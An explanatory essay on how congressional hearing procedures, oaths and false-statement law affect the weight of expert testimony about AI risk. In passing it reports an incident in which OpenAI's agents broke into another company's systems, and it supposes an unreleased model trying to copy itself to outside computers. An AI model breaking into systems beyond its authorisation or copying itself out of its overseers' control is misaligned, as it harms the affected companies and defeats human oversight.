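# How congressional testimony procedures affect the weight of claims about AI risk

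## How Congress takes evidence from expert witnesses

At a congressional hearing, a committee of the US Senate or House of Representatives gathers information, mostly by listening to witnesses and then questioning them. In recent years some witnesses have made catastrophic-risk claims, which are warnings that artificial intelligence could cause mass death, loss of human control or harm on a similar scale. How much weight such a claim deserves depends partly on what the committee did to check it, and committees check much less than the formality of a hearing suggests.

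Two 2023 hearings of the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law show how these procedures work. The subcommittee's chair was Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and its ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) was Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. The witnesses on May 16 were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longstanding critic of current AI methods; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The witnesses on July 25 were Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

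### Legislative and investigative hearings

*Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), a short guide by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, the Congressional Research Service, divides hearings into legislative, oversight, investigative and confirmation hearings. Committees hold legislative hearings to gather views and facts for possible legislation, and can do so before anyone has written a bill. They hold investigative hearings to find out what happened or who was responsible, usually after an allegation of wrongdoing by officials, private individuals or companies.

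Both of the 2023 hearings had "Oversight of A.I." in their titles, which is a little misleading because their purpose was legislative. In Congress, oversight means reviewing how the executive branch carries out policy, and no agency was under review on either day. In the official record of the July hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal said the goal was "to lay the ground for legislation".

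Each chamber applies one set of rules to every type of hearing, so a hearing's label doesn't change a witness's formal rights or duties. But investigative hearings are more likely to be adversarial, and their witnesses more often appear under subpoena (a legal order to attend) and under oath. A witness at a legislative hearing who predicts a disaster some years off accuses nobody in particular, so there is usually no accused party with a strong reason to look for flaws in the prediction.

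### Who gets to testify

Nobody can testify without an invitation. Committee staff look for candidates and often interview them first, and the chair, who belongs to the majority party, usually sends the formal letter. *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a Congressional Research Service guide to arranging witnesses, reports that committees generally try to have a range of views represented but may decide to invite only witnesses who hold particular views. The Senate Finance Committee instructs its staff by rule to try for a balance of views early in its hearings, but this rule does not bind other committees.

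Committees sometimes include a celebrity among the witnesses to attract media coverage of an issue. They can also arrange the order of witnesses so that one responds to another, or put witnesses who disagree on the same panel.

The main formal protection against a one-sided witness list is the minority witness rule. In the House, a committee's minority-party members may call their own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing if a majority of them ask the chair before it ends. The Senate has a similar rule for every committee except Appropriations. The House rule dates from the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) describes it as a "backstop" that members rarely invoke, because the majority normally negotiates and agrees to invite some minority witnesses. When members invoke it, as they did on the House Financial Services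 Committee in April 2017, they get a further day of hearings. The majority still chooses the date and place, decides whether to swear in the witnesses, and can hold everyone to the announced subject.

The rule protects disagreement between parties but doesn't guarantee disagreement between experts. Blumenthal called the approach in May "very deeply and broadly bipartisan", and Hawley was as worried about the technology as Blumenthal was, though not always about the same things. When both parties share a concern, neither has much reason to demand a sceptic. A panel could consist entirely of people who expect catastrophe, or entirely of people who think the idea silly, without breaking any rule on witness selection.

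### The invitation and the written statement

The letter of invitation gives the purpose, subject, date and place of the hearing, and may limit how long the witness can speak. Staff sometimes talk to witnesses beforehand to answer questions and go over procedure. Most people accept the invitation, since a hearing is a good place to publicise their opinions. A committee can subpoena those who refuse, though subpoenas are most common in investigations.

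House chairs must usually announce a hearing at least a week ahead. Outside critics then have a few days to write to the committee, but they have no right to be heard.

Before the hearing, each witness files a written statement, which may be much longer than the spoken testimony. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) notes that committees seldom limit its length. Senate rules require the statement at least one day in advance, except for the Appropriations Committee, but the chair and ranking member can waive the requirement, for instance when the invitation went out late. Individual committees commonly ask for the statement 24 to 72 hours ahead.

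The House asks for written statements "to the greatest extent practicable" and tells committees to post them online 24 hours before the witness appears if they can, and no later than a day afterwards. Witnesses from outside government must also attach a disclosure of certain financial and organizational ties. Missing the deadline carries a modest risk for a House witness. According to *House Rules Which Govern the Committee Hearing Process*, an archived guide for House committees, a member may object to putting a statement in the record because it is late, regardless of its quality.

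The advance deadline is in principle the best chance anyone has to examine a claim, because staff can read the statement, summarise it for members and draft questions about its weak points. But they may have only one day to do this for several witnesses, on a subject where the relevant papers are long and technical.

### Five minutes each

At the hearing, members make opening remarks and the chair introduces the witnesses. The chair may put the witnesses under oath. Most committees rarely do this at legislative hearings, although the Judiciary subcommittee did on both days in 2023. Each witness then briefly summarizes their written statement aloud and answers questions.

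In the House, the five-minute rule entitles every committee member to five minutes with each witness. In practice, according to the archived House guide, members usually get five minutes for a whole panel. If a member puts one question to three witnesses and divides the time equally, each witness has less than 100 seconds to answer, because asking the question uses part of the five minutes.

The Senate has no chamber-wide limit on each senator's questioning time, but several committees have set one, often five minutes. Blumenthal allowed seven-minute rounds at both AI hearings, which gives each of the three witnesses 140 seconds if the time is split evenly. Thirteen senators attended some part of the May hearing and five attended some part of the July one, which lasted two and a quarter hours, so the July witnesses had more time with each questioner.

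Members commonly take turns by party and seniority, though some committees use an "early bird" system, in which those who arrive first ask first. To find out how a witness arrived at a date or a percentage, a senator has to ask what data it rests on, then what assumptions connect the data to the conclusion, then what would change the witness's mind. The senator's turn may well end before the witness finishes the second answer. The next senator can continue that line of questioning, but may instead ask about another subject, such as children's privacy.

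Rounds of questioning stay short largely because every member wants a turn, but House committees could allow longer ones without changing any House rule. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) explains that a committee may, by its own rule or by a motion, let chosen members question a witness for up to an hour in total, with equal time for the two parties. It may give committee staff up to an hour on the same terms. In the 117th Congress (2021–22), one House committee used this power to hold a roundtable with up to 30 minutes of extended questioning per witness, and let members and witnesses go back and forth.

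### After the witnesses leave

The hearing record is the official file of a hearing: the transcript, the written statements, documents that members and others submit, and any later written answers. Chairs usually keep it open for a while after the meeting ends so that evidence can still be added. Blumenthal allowed one week in May and two in July.

Members can use this period to send a witness questions for the record, which the witness answers in writing. The five-minute clock does not apply to these questions. Witnesses and people who never appeared may also submit further material. In May, Blumenthal encouraged the panel to submit manuscripts they were about to publish.

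Senate committees must put a transcript or recording of any open hearing online within 21 business days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015), House transcripts must be verbatim or close to it, and speakers may correct only technical, grammatical and typographical errors. A House witness therefore cannot soften a prediction when correcting the transcript.

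Committees then usually publish the whole file, often through the Government Publishing Office, although the House does not strictly require printing. Both 2023 records carry a 2024 imprint. According to the contents list of the May record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the spoken proceedings fill the first 56 pages and the submissions run on to page 1,481. A single report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which Blumenthal submitted, takes up well over 1,200 of those pages. Because the report and the sworn testimony are in the same official volume, a later author can truthfully cite either one to a Senate hearing. The citation establishes that somebody said or submitted the material, but not that anyone checked it.

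### How a court would handle the same expert

Federal courts screen expert opinion before admitting it as evidence. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side calling an expert must persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets four requirements. The expert's specialised knowledge must help the judge or jury with a question in the case. The testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data and come from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion must reliably apply those methods to the facts. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested factors judges might consider: whether the theory can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. The judge can keep an opinion that fails Rule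 702 from the jury.

An expert who is allowed to testify in court then faces cross-examination by a lawyer whose client stands to lose if the jury believes the testimony. The judge can cut off repetition or harassment, but questioners don't rotate every five minutes. In a civil case, the lawyer has normally had the expert's report for weeks or months and may have questioned the expert under oath before the trial.

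Unlike courts, congressional committees have no reliability test for expert testimony and no opposing party to challenge it. House Rule XI makes a committee "the sole judge of the pertinence of the testimony and evidence" at its hearings. Testimony is pertinent if it bears on the subject that the committee announced. A prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2035 is pertinent to a hearing on AI whether the witness based it on ten years of experiments or on no research at all. The Senate's standing rules contain no reliability test either. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* notes that committees "in each case determine how they will conduct examinations". A House witness may bring a lawyer to advise on the witness's constitutional rights, but no lawyer appears for an opposing side because a hearing formally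 has none.

The House Intelligence Committee comes closest to an exception. Anyone who believes that testimony at one of its public hearings could damage their reputation may send the committee a sworn statement and propose questions for cross-examining other witnesses. This helps people whom a witness has maligned, but does little to ensure that a forecast is accurate.

There are reasons for Congress not to screen expert witnesses as courts do. A court uses expert evidence to take money or liberty from a particular party, whereas a bad forecast heard by a committee has no legal effect unless a bill is drafted, amended and passed. Committees also need to hear opinions and interests that no court would admit as expertise. And the majority party would control the screening, so it would always be tempted to find the other side's experts unreliable.

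Predictions of human extinction have no measured error rate, which is a further difficulty peculiar to catastrophic risk. A committee that applied the *Daubert* factors strictly might exclude the people who expect disaster, and for much the same reason it would have to exclude the people who confidently rule it out.

Still, because expert testimony doesn't have to meet a standard before Congress hears it, members and later readers of the record have to sort good claims from bad. At the July hearing, while discussing election disinformation, Russell praised the courts for having "standards for finding out what the truth is" without dictating what the truth is, but the committee he was speaking to has no such standards for its own witnesses.

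### Unsupported claims, and five kinds of claim

An unsupported claim is one that a witness offers without evidence or reasoning that a reader of the hearing record could check. It may still be true, since the witness may be right by luck or may have excellent evidence that an employer will not release. The test applies to the whole record, so a claim made without evidence in a five-minute spoken summary counts as supported if the written statement supplies the data behind it.

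What counts as support for a witness's claim depends on the kind of claim. Testimony about AI risk mostly consists of five kinds. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of claim | Invented example | What a reader would need in order to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about one's own organization | "Forty of our employees work full time on testing models for dangerous abilities." | Staff records, or someone with access to them |
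| A test result | "In March our model correctly answered 31 of 50 questions about handling a dangerous virus." | The questions, the scoring method, and how well people do on the same test |
| A forecast | "By 2030 an AI system will be able to design a new pathogen without expert help." | The present evidence, and the reasoning that leads from it to 2030 |
| A probability | "I put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at one in ten." | The considerations behind the number, and the witness's past accuracy with similar numbers |
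| A policy opinion | "Congress should require a licence to train the most powerful models." | The factual premises, and the values that the witness applies to them |

The first two claims concern things that have already happened. The witness or the witness's employer is in a position to know whether they are true, and an outsider with the right documents could find out. No document can settle a forecast on the day of the hearing, though in this example it will eventually be possible to check whether the forecast was right. A probability is harder still to check. If humanity survives the century, that won't prove wrong a witness who put the chance of extinction at one in ten, because the same estimate gave survival a nine in ten chance. Judging the witness's numbers would require comparing a long series of such estimates with what happened, which is impossible for extinction because it can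 happen only once. A policy opinion is not true or false in the same way, although its premises may be.

Catastrophic-risk claims are mostly forecasts and probabilities, but witnesses often combine them with other kinds of claims. For example, a witness might say, "Our tests show that within three years these systems will help terrorists kill millions." This joins a test result about an existing model to a forecast about models that nobody has built, though the whole sentence sounds like a laboratory finding. The tests might be flawless even if the forecast is a guess. A careful questioner would ask separately for the support for each, which is hard to do in five minutes of questioning but easy in writing.

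## When witnesses on AI testify under oath

Before testifying under oath, a witness promises aloud to tell the truth. A witness who knowingly breaks that promise on a material point, meaning one that could influence the committee's decisions, commits perjury. The oath requires only honesty, so a witness can offer a forecast with no evidence behind it, provided they believe it. An oath can still make a prediction sound more credible, so it helps to know which AI witnesses took one and why.

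Most witnesses before Congress testify unsworn, but all six at the 2023 Judiciary hearings took the oath, so readers can't assume that a warning about AI was given under oath or that it wasn't.

### Who decides

A federal statute allows any senator to administer the oath to a witness, but committee rules commonly let the committee's leaders decide whether witnesses testify under oath, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most Senate committees can hear testimony with one member present, but some require more for sworn testimony. The Armed Services Committee, for example, normally needs three members, including one from the minority party.

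House Rule XI allows the chair, or a committee member whom the chair designates, to administer oaths to witnesses. Minority members who distrust one of the majority's witnesses can ask for an oath, but they cannot administer it unless the chair designates one of them.

The House Oversight Committee's rules include the wording of the oath. The presiding member asks witnesses whether they "solemnly swear or affirm" that their testimony will be "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth". (Affirming is for people who object to swearing.) Even under this rule, the presiding member "may" administer the oath but is not required to.

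Most House committees rarely require an oath, but the Congressional Research Service reported in 2015 that some committees and subcommittees had a tradition of swearing in every witness. According to its 2026 guide, oaths in the Senate are more common at confirmation and investigative hearings. Neither guide gives counts, so it is hard to say how often committees require oaths.

### Which AI witnesses have sworn

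On May 16, 2023, Richard Blumenthal told the panel that "our custom on the Judiciary Committee is to swear in our witnesses". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Sam Altman, Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery then took the oath. On July 25, Blumenthal again cited "the custom of our Committee" before swearing in Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

Other committees have skipped this step. The transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025) shows the chair, Ted Cruz, introducing four technology executives and going straight to Altman's opening statement. In the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the chair, John Moolenaar, likewise introduced three witnesses and gave the first one the floor.

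It is harder to tell whether witnesses testified under oath at two hearings from 2026. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the witnesses at a House hearing in June, and *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) lists those at a Senate hearing in September, but these lists don't show whether the witnesses were sworn in.

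| Date | Committee | Main witnesses | Sworn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 16, 2023 | Senate Judiciary, privacy and technology subcommittee | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Gary Marcus (New York University), Christina Montgomery (IBM) | Yes |
| July 25, 2023 | Senate Judiciary, privacy and technology subcommittee | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal), Stuart Russell (UC Berkeley) | Yes |
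| May 8, 2025 | Senate Commerce | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Intrator (CoreWeave), Brad Smith (Microsoft) | No oath recorded before testimony began |
| June 25, 2025 | House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | Thomas Mahnken (Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments), Mark Beall (AI Policy Network), Jack Clark (Anthropic) | No oath recorded before testimony began |
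| June 4, 2026 | House Homeland Security, cybersecurity subcommittee | Sandra Joyce (Google), Chris Meserole (Frontier Model Forum), Jack Cable (Corridor Security) | Unknown |
| September 30, 2026 | Senate Homeland Security, disaster management subcommittee | Chris Painter (METR), Marius Hobbhahn (Apollo Research), Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project), Paul Ohm (Georgetown University) | Unknown |

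"Unknown" here does not mean "no". *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) contains the text of his five-minute talk, which opens with thanks to the chairman, as it would whether or not he had just taken an oath. The September hearing also dealt largely with a real incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. This made it more like an investigation than the other five hearings were, which may have made an oath more likely, but this is only a guess.

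The 2025 entries are more certain. The Judiciary transcripts note the swearing-in in square brackets, so the absence of that note between the introductions and the testimony in an official transcript is good evidence that the witnesses took no oath.

### Habit, not gravity

Altman's two appearances are useful to compare because he held the same job at both. He testified under oath in 2023 but apparently not in 2025. The subject might explain the difference, since senators wanted to hear about dangers in 2023, while the 2025 hearing was mostly about computing power and competition with China.

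The House Select Committee's hearing counts against that explanation. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight a rogue AI army, and called the scenario a wake-up call for Congress. Beall told members that humans might lose control of very advanced AI, and that in the wrong hands and without guardrails, such systems could destroy power grids and create incurable viruses. The transcript shows no oath before he made these very grave claims.

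In July 2023, Blumenthal spoke of human extinction in his opening statement, but he gave custom, rather than the seriousness of the subject, as the reason for the oath. Montgomery, a corporate privacy officer, took the same oath as Altman.

Committee habit is the best available explanation for why some of these hearings were sworn and others weren't. The same man chaired both sworn hearings, and each time he described the oath as the committee's custom. The Congressional Research Service describes traditions of this kind in the House. The table alone can't separate his preferences from his committee's, because it has only four settled cases and he chaired both sworn hearings in the same year. If one AI warning was sworn and another wasn't, the difference therefore mainly reflects which committee held the hearing.

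### Do oaths make people more honest?

An oath could still be useful if it made witnesses more truthful, and psychologists have a reason to expect this even when nobody enforces it. On one theory, people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. A promise made beforehand reminds them of the standard and makes their excuses less convincing.

Earlier experiments on whether oaths make people more honest had given mixed results, partly because each tried a different oath in a different setting. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, therefore tested 21 oaths in one study of 21,506 people in the UK and the US. (*Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*.) A group of 44 researchers chose 20 of the oaths from 98 interventions they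 had proposed. The 21st was a plain baseline oath, in which people declared that they would provide honest information in the study. A control group took no oath.

Participants played an online tax game. They sorted odd and even numbers over four timed rounds and earned a penny for each second left over, averaging 49 pence. Then they reported their earnings and paid 35% of the reported amount in tax, which went to the Red Cross. The researchers knew each person's actual earnings, so they could see who lied and by how much, but lying carried no penalty. Someone with average earnings could gain about 17 pence by claiming to have earned nothing.

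Chance decided which oath each person saw, whether it came before the sorting or just before the report, and whether they ticked a box or retyped the words. The main measure was the share of true income that people reported. These are the results for the control group and four of the oaths:

| Oath | Average share of income reported | People who under-reported | Clearly better than no oath? |
|---|---|---|---|
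| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% | – |
| Baseline: "I hereby declare" | 85.0% | 27.5% | No |
| "I hereby swear upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% | No |
| Acknowledges that the study forbids misreporting | 89.4% | 21.5% | Yes |
| Promises honesty specifically when reporting income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% | Yes |

Across all 21 oaths, the average share rose by 3.9 percentage points over the control group, a standardized effect of 0.09, which is below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small. Ten of the oaths did clearly better than no oath after a correction for the number of comparisons, with gains of 4.5 to 8.5 points. The best one nearly halved the tax lost to cheating, from 21.9% to 11.6%.

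The oaths that worked best named the exact behaviour or stated the rule. Zickfeld and colleagues suggest that these oaths removed ambiguity people could otherwise have used as an excuse. Appeals to character, trust and empathy had little effect.

This is not very encouraging for Congress, whose traditional oath is solemn and completely general. The closest oaths in the experiment were the baseline and the one that invoked honor, and neither clearly beat having no oath. But this doesn't show that the congressional oath is useless, because nobody tested it, and none of the 20 special oaths reliably beat the baseline once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Intuition is a poor guide too, since the researchers' own predictions of which oaths would do best had almost no correlation with the results (0.07).

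Other experiments mostly find modest benefits. An earlier meta-analysis of 124 effects, which Zickfeld and colleagues discuss, put the average effect at 0.27, but this fell to as little as 0.14 after corrections for journals' tendency to publish positive results. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* pooled seven studies and found a reduction of 0.13. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, the share of dishonest messages in a communication game fell from 56% to 41% when players could sign a truth-telling oath, although the statistical evidence for the overall drop was weak. Selfish lies at the other player's expense fell the most.

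*Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?* has perhaps the most suggestive result for expert testimony. Online workers reported how many heads they had tossed, and an oath sharply reduced the number who claimed a perfect ten, the most brazen lie. It had a negligible effect on how many shirked their work. An expert who gives a forecast without having done the work behind it is doing something much more like shirking than lying.

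### Why a tax game differs from expert testimony

Participants in the tax game had just seen their earnings on a screen, so anyone who reported less was lying. A witness who predicts that AI will escape human control by 2030 has no known answer to misreport. If the prediction fails, the witness was wrong but probably not dishonest, and an oath cannot prevent honest mistakes.

Some testimony does resemble the game. When Amodei told the subcommittee in July 2023 that Anthropic had spent six months studying how AI might help people misuse biology, he was in a position to know whether the study took place and what it found. An executive could be tempted to slightly overstate a test result or leave out an awkward one, much as a player might slightly underreport their income. An oath is most likely to help with claims like these, about a witness's own organization and its tests.

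The incentives also differ. A player risked 17 pence and stayed anonymous, while a chief executive may have billions of dollars at stake in what Congress does next. The executive therefore has a stronger motive to distort the truth, but also a public reputation to lose. Players faced no penalty for breaking their oath, whereas lying under oath to Congress can be prosecuted as perjury. Zickfeld's collaborators considered testing punishment but voted to leave it out because they could not add it to every condition, including the control group. The experiment therefore measured the effect of an oath without the threat of punishment, which if anything understates the effect a legally binding oath might have.

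The timing of the congressional oath weakens its effect. In the experiment, people who saw the oath just before reporting their income were slightly more honest than people who saw it earlier. A congressional witness has usually filed a written statement containing the main claims at least a day before taking the oath, so the oath can prompt second thoughts only about the spoken summary and the answers to questions. Witnesses who know the committee's custom will expect the oath while drafting, but probably few write differently because of it.

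### Should Congress swear in every AI witness?

Requiring witnesses to testify under oath would be easy. Swearing in a panel takes less than a minute, and neither 2023 transcript records an objection. The House Oversight Committee could make its oath compulsory by changing "may" to "shall" in its rules.

Swearing in every witness would also be fairer. A chair who swears in only some witnesses implies that they can't be trusted, but nobody could take offence at an oath that everyone takes. Later readers would no longer need to check transcripts to find out whether a particular warning was given under oath.

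The best argument for swearing in AI witnesses is that some of their testimony relies on private information. Members can look up the public statistics an economist cites, but when an AI company describes what its unreleased model did in an internal test, the committee often has only the company's word. Honesty matters more there than almost anywhere else in AI testimony, so even a small improvement in it would be worth the minute it takes to administer an oath.

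Sceptics can reply that an oath is a ceremony that adds no evidence for the claim itself. Suppose a witness puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in ten. An oath gives the committee slightly more reason to think the witness believes that number, but the committee probably had little reason to doubt this before, and it still doesn't know where the number came from. Worse, some listeners may mistake a sworn guess for a finding. The experiments measured whether people lied, not whether audiences believed them too readily, so they don't help us judge how serious this danger is.

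The sceptics seem to be right about forecasts and probabilities. Their argument is much weaker for facts about a company, where the main worry is that the witness knows the truth and won't tell it.

Another objection is that universal oaths would deter volunteers. Most expert witnesses are invited and can decline. Lawyers already worry about "perjury traps", in which a committee questions someone at length in the hope of catching a false statement. *The Risky Fifth*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes how Anthony Fauci, the former government infectious-disease official, invoked his constitutional right against self-incrimination more than 100 times at a Senate hearing in July 2026. A week earlier, the House Judiciary Committee had referred the former prosecutor Jack Smith for possible criminal charges based on one passage from an hours-long deposition.

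Those were bitter political fights over past conduct, and a computer scientist explaining a forecast faces far less danger. The Judiciary Committee's custom of swearing in witnesses did not keep the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, or two of the world's best-known AI researchers, from testifying in 2023. Altman did decline to appear at the September 2026 hearing, according to Josh Hawley, who chaired it. But an advocacy group had sued OpenAI the day before over the incident under discussion. A lawsuit like that is reason enough for a company's lawyers to prefer silence, with or without an oath. Since a deliberate lie to Congress can be a crime even when unsworn, an oath adds less legal risk than a witness might expect.

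An oath may deter some witnesses without anyone noticing, since the hearing record can't show who declined an invitation over it. If so, it probably deters the wrong people. A junior employee who doubts an employer's safety tests and has no lawyer has more to fear from a misstatement than a chief executive with a legal team. A cautious academic may also worry more than a confident colleague about swearing to an uncertain claim. Requiring an oath, which is meant to improve the evidence, could therefore leave committees with more confident witnesses whose arguments are no better.

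The case for swearing in company witnesses who describe their own systems seems stronger than the case for swearing in forecasters. Committees would struggle to apply that distinction, though, because the same person often describes a system and makes a forecast in one sentence. After the oath, a chair could also ask witnesses to identify which of their statements report measurements and which are predictions. The most successful oath in the tax experiment was similarly specific, although it did not reliably outperform the plain one. Even if the request made nobody more honest, members would learn which statements they could ask to see the data for.

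## When a false statement to Congress is a crime

A witness who has not taken an oath cannot commit perjury, but a separate federal law makes it a crime to deceive Congress deliberately in certain settings, whether or not the speaker is under oath. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison, the same as for perjury. Congress limited how this law applies to statements made to Congress itself, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the law covers an ordinary hearing on AI.

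### Perjury and the false-statement offence

Both crimes are in Title 18 of the US Code, which collects federal criminal law. Perjury before Congress comes under section 1621. The Justice Department's *Perjury*, an archived page of guidance for prosecutors, explains that a newer perjury law, section 1623, applies only to federal courts and grand juries. The false-statement offence is section 1001. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) sets out what prosecutors must prove for each:

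| | Perjury (section 1621) | False-statement offence (section 1001) |
|---|---|---|
| Oath | Required | Not required |
| Falsity | A false statement | A false statement, a false document, or concealment of a fact that the person had a legal duty to disclose |
| Knowledge | The witness does not believe the statement and makes it willfully | The person knows the statement is false, or deliberately avoids finding out, and acts willfully |
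| Materiality | The statement could influence the body hearing it | The same |
| Special limit for Congress | None | Apart from administrative matters, only an "investigation or review" |
| Maximum prison term | Five years | Five years, or eight in cases involving terrorism or certain sex offences |

To commit perjury, a witness must have sworn an oath before a "competent tribunal". In *Christoffel v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court overturned a union leader's perjury conviction because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that a quorum of the House committee was present when he testified. A quorum for hearing testimony can be as small as two members in the House, according to *Staff Depositions in Congressional Investigations* (Shampansky, 1999). Shampansky found too few court decisions to say whether a witness who lies under oath to committee staff, with no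 members present, commits perjury.

Neither law punishes an honest mistake or a sincere but badly founded prediction. The Supreme Court has distinguished willfully false testimony from testimony that is wrong because of confusion or a faulty memory. But section 1001 treats people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they knew it. If the head of an AI company told staff not to pass on bad safety results, then assured a committee that there were none, ignorance would be a poor defence.

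A lie is material if it had a natural tendency to influence the committee, or could have influenced it, even if every senator saw through it. At a hearing on whether to regulate AI companies, a false figure for the number of employees working on safety would probably be material, but a false account of the witness's journey to Washington would not.

A false statement is usually easier to prosecute under section 1001 than as perjury under section 1621. In perjury cases, an old rule of evidence bars prosecutors from proving testimony false with one person's uncorroborated word. Courts do not apply that rule to section 1001, so prosecutors may prefer to use that section even when the witness was under oath.

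Section 1001 is also a more realistic threat to a company than a perjury charge. A corporation is generally liable for crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their authority and at least partly for its benefit. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts have convicted corporations under section 1001, but rarely if ever for perjured testimony. The maximum fine for an organization is $500,000, or twice the gain or loss from the offence if that is more. A $500,000 fine would matter little to a leading AI company. A fine based on gain or loss might be large enough to matter, but prosecutors would have to show how much money the lie had made or cost.

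Taking back a lie does not undo the crime under section 1001, but a very quick correction may make it harder to prove that the lie could have influenced anyone. A witness who notices a misstatement soon after a hearing therefore has good reason to write to the committee that day.

### True answers that mislead

A literally true answer is not perjury, even if the witness gives it in order to mislead. The Supreme Court established this in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked Samuel Bronston, a film producer testifying under oath, whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had one. Bronston replied that his company had once had an account in Zurich. This was true, but he didn't mention that he had also had a personal account.

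A jury convicted him of perjury, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. The justices accepted that he might have meant his answer to evade the question. But they said the remedy for an unresponsive answer was the "questioner's acuity", meaning that the lawyer should have noticed and asked again.

Lower courts have declined to read *Bronston* broadly, and ambiguity in a question usually doesn't protect a witness who gives a false answer. The question must be fundamentally ambiguous to defeat a charge, and the same is true under section 1001.

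*Bronston* matters a good deal for testimony about AI systems because a company may have many models, versions and tests. A senator might ask whether any of a company's models has ever tried to copy itself to outside computers, and the chief executive might reply that the model released in March has never done so. That answer may be true even if an unreleased model tried it twice in May. A trial lawyer would probably notice that the answer covered only one model, but a senator with two minutes left may well move on.

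The ban on concealment in section 1001 may not help either. It applies only where the person had a legal duty to disclose the fact, and courts look for a specific duty, such as one in a statute or regulation. A company executive who volunteers to testify about AI has no obvious duty to list every worrying test result. The best protection against such omissions is a precise question, such as one that covers every model the company has trained, including unreleased ones.

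### Where the limit for Congress came from

In 1955 the Supreme Court held that an earlier version of section 1001, which referred to any "department or agency" of the United States, covered false statements made to an office of the legislative branch. The Court overruled that decision in *Hubbard v. United States* (1995), a case about false statements in unsworn bankruptcy court filings, and held that a court was neither a department nor an agency. Several lower courts then took *Hubbard* to mean that the law applied only to false statements made to the executive branch.

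Congress closed the gap with the False Statements Accountability Act of 1996, which extended section 1001 to all three branches. The act also added exceptions, which the Justice Department's *1996 Amendments to 18 U.S.C. § 1001* explains. Parties to a court case and their lawyers are exempt for what they submit to the judge, because the fear of prosecution might make them argue less freely. The department calls the exception for Congress a "legislative function exception". It is meant partly to protect the flow of submissions from constituents, so that a voter who exaggerates in a letter to a senator doesn't have to worry about prison.

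This second exception, in section 1001(c), leaves only two kinds of congressional business in which a false statement can be an offence. One is administrative matters, such as claims for payment, purchasing and personnel. The other is "any investigation or review" conducted under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress, and consistent with the rules of the House or Senate (section 1001(c)(2)).

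The leading case on these words arose from a prank by a Capitol Police officer named James Pickett. In November 2001, a few weeks after someone had mailed anthrax to a senator, Pickett left a small pile of white powder, apparently artificial sweetener, at a security post near a tunnel to the Capitol. Beside it he left a note inviting the reader to inhale and saying this was a police training exercise. A jury convicted him under section 1001, and the judge sentenced him to two years' probation and 200 hours of community service.

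A federal appeals court in Washington threw out Pickett's conviction. In *United States of America v. James Joseph Pickett*, Sentelle (2004) wrote for the court that the "investigation or review" requirement is an element of the crime. Prosecutors must therefore state it in the indictment and prove it to a jury beyond reasonable doubt, and they had done neither.

The government had argued that the investigation of the joke itself met the requirement. Sentelle replied that a statement can't be made in an investigation that doesn't exist yet, and that on this theory almost any prosecuted lie would qualify, which would make the limit meaningless. The government also relied on the anthrax investigation already under way. The court rejected that too, because the false statement has to be made in the investigation, not just at the same time and on the same subject.

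After *Pickett*, a company's lie about AI isn't a crime merely because a committee is looking into AI at the time. A chief executive who misleads a senator over dinner has probably not made the statement in an investigation or review. The same statement could be a crime if the executive made it while testifying at a committee hearing that was itself an investigation or review.

### Does a legislative hearing on AI qualify?

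The court in *Pickett* didn't settle this, because it had no need to define "review". An investigative hearing clearly qualifies, and the September 2026 Senate hearing that followed the break-in by OpenAI's agents probably would too. But most of the well-known testimony about catastrophic risk comes from legislative hearings.

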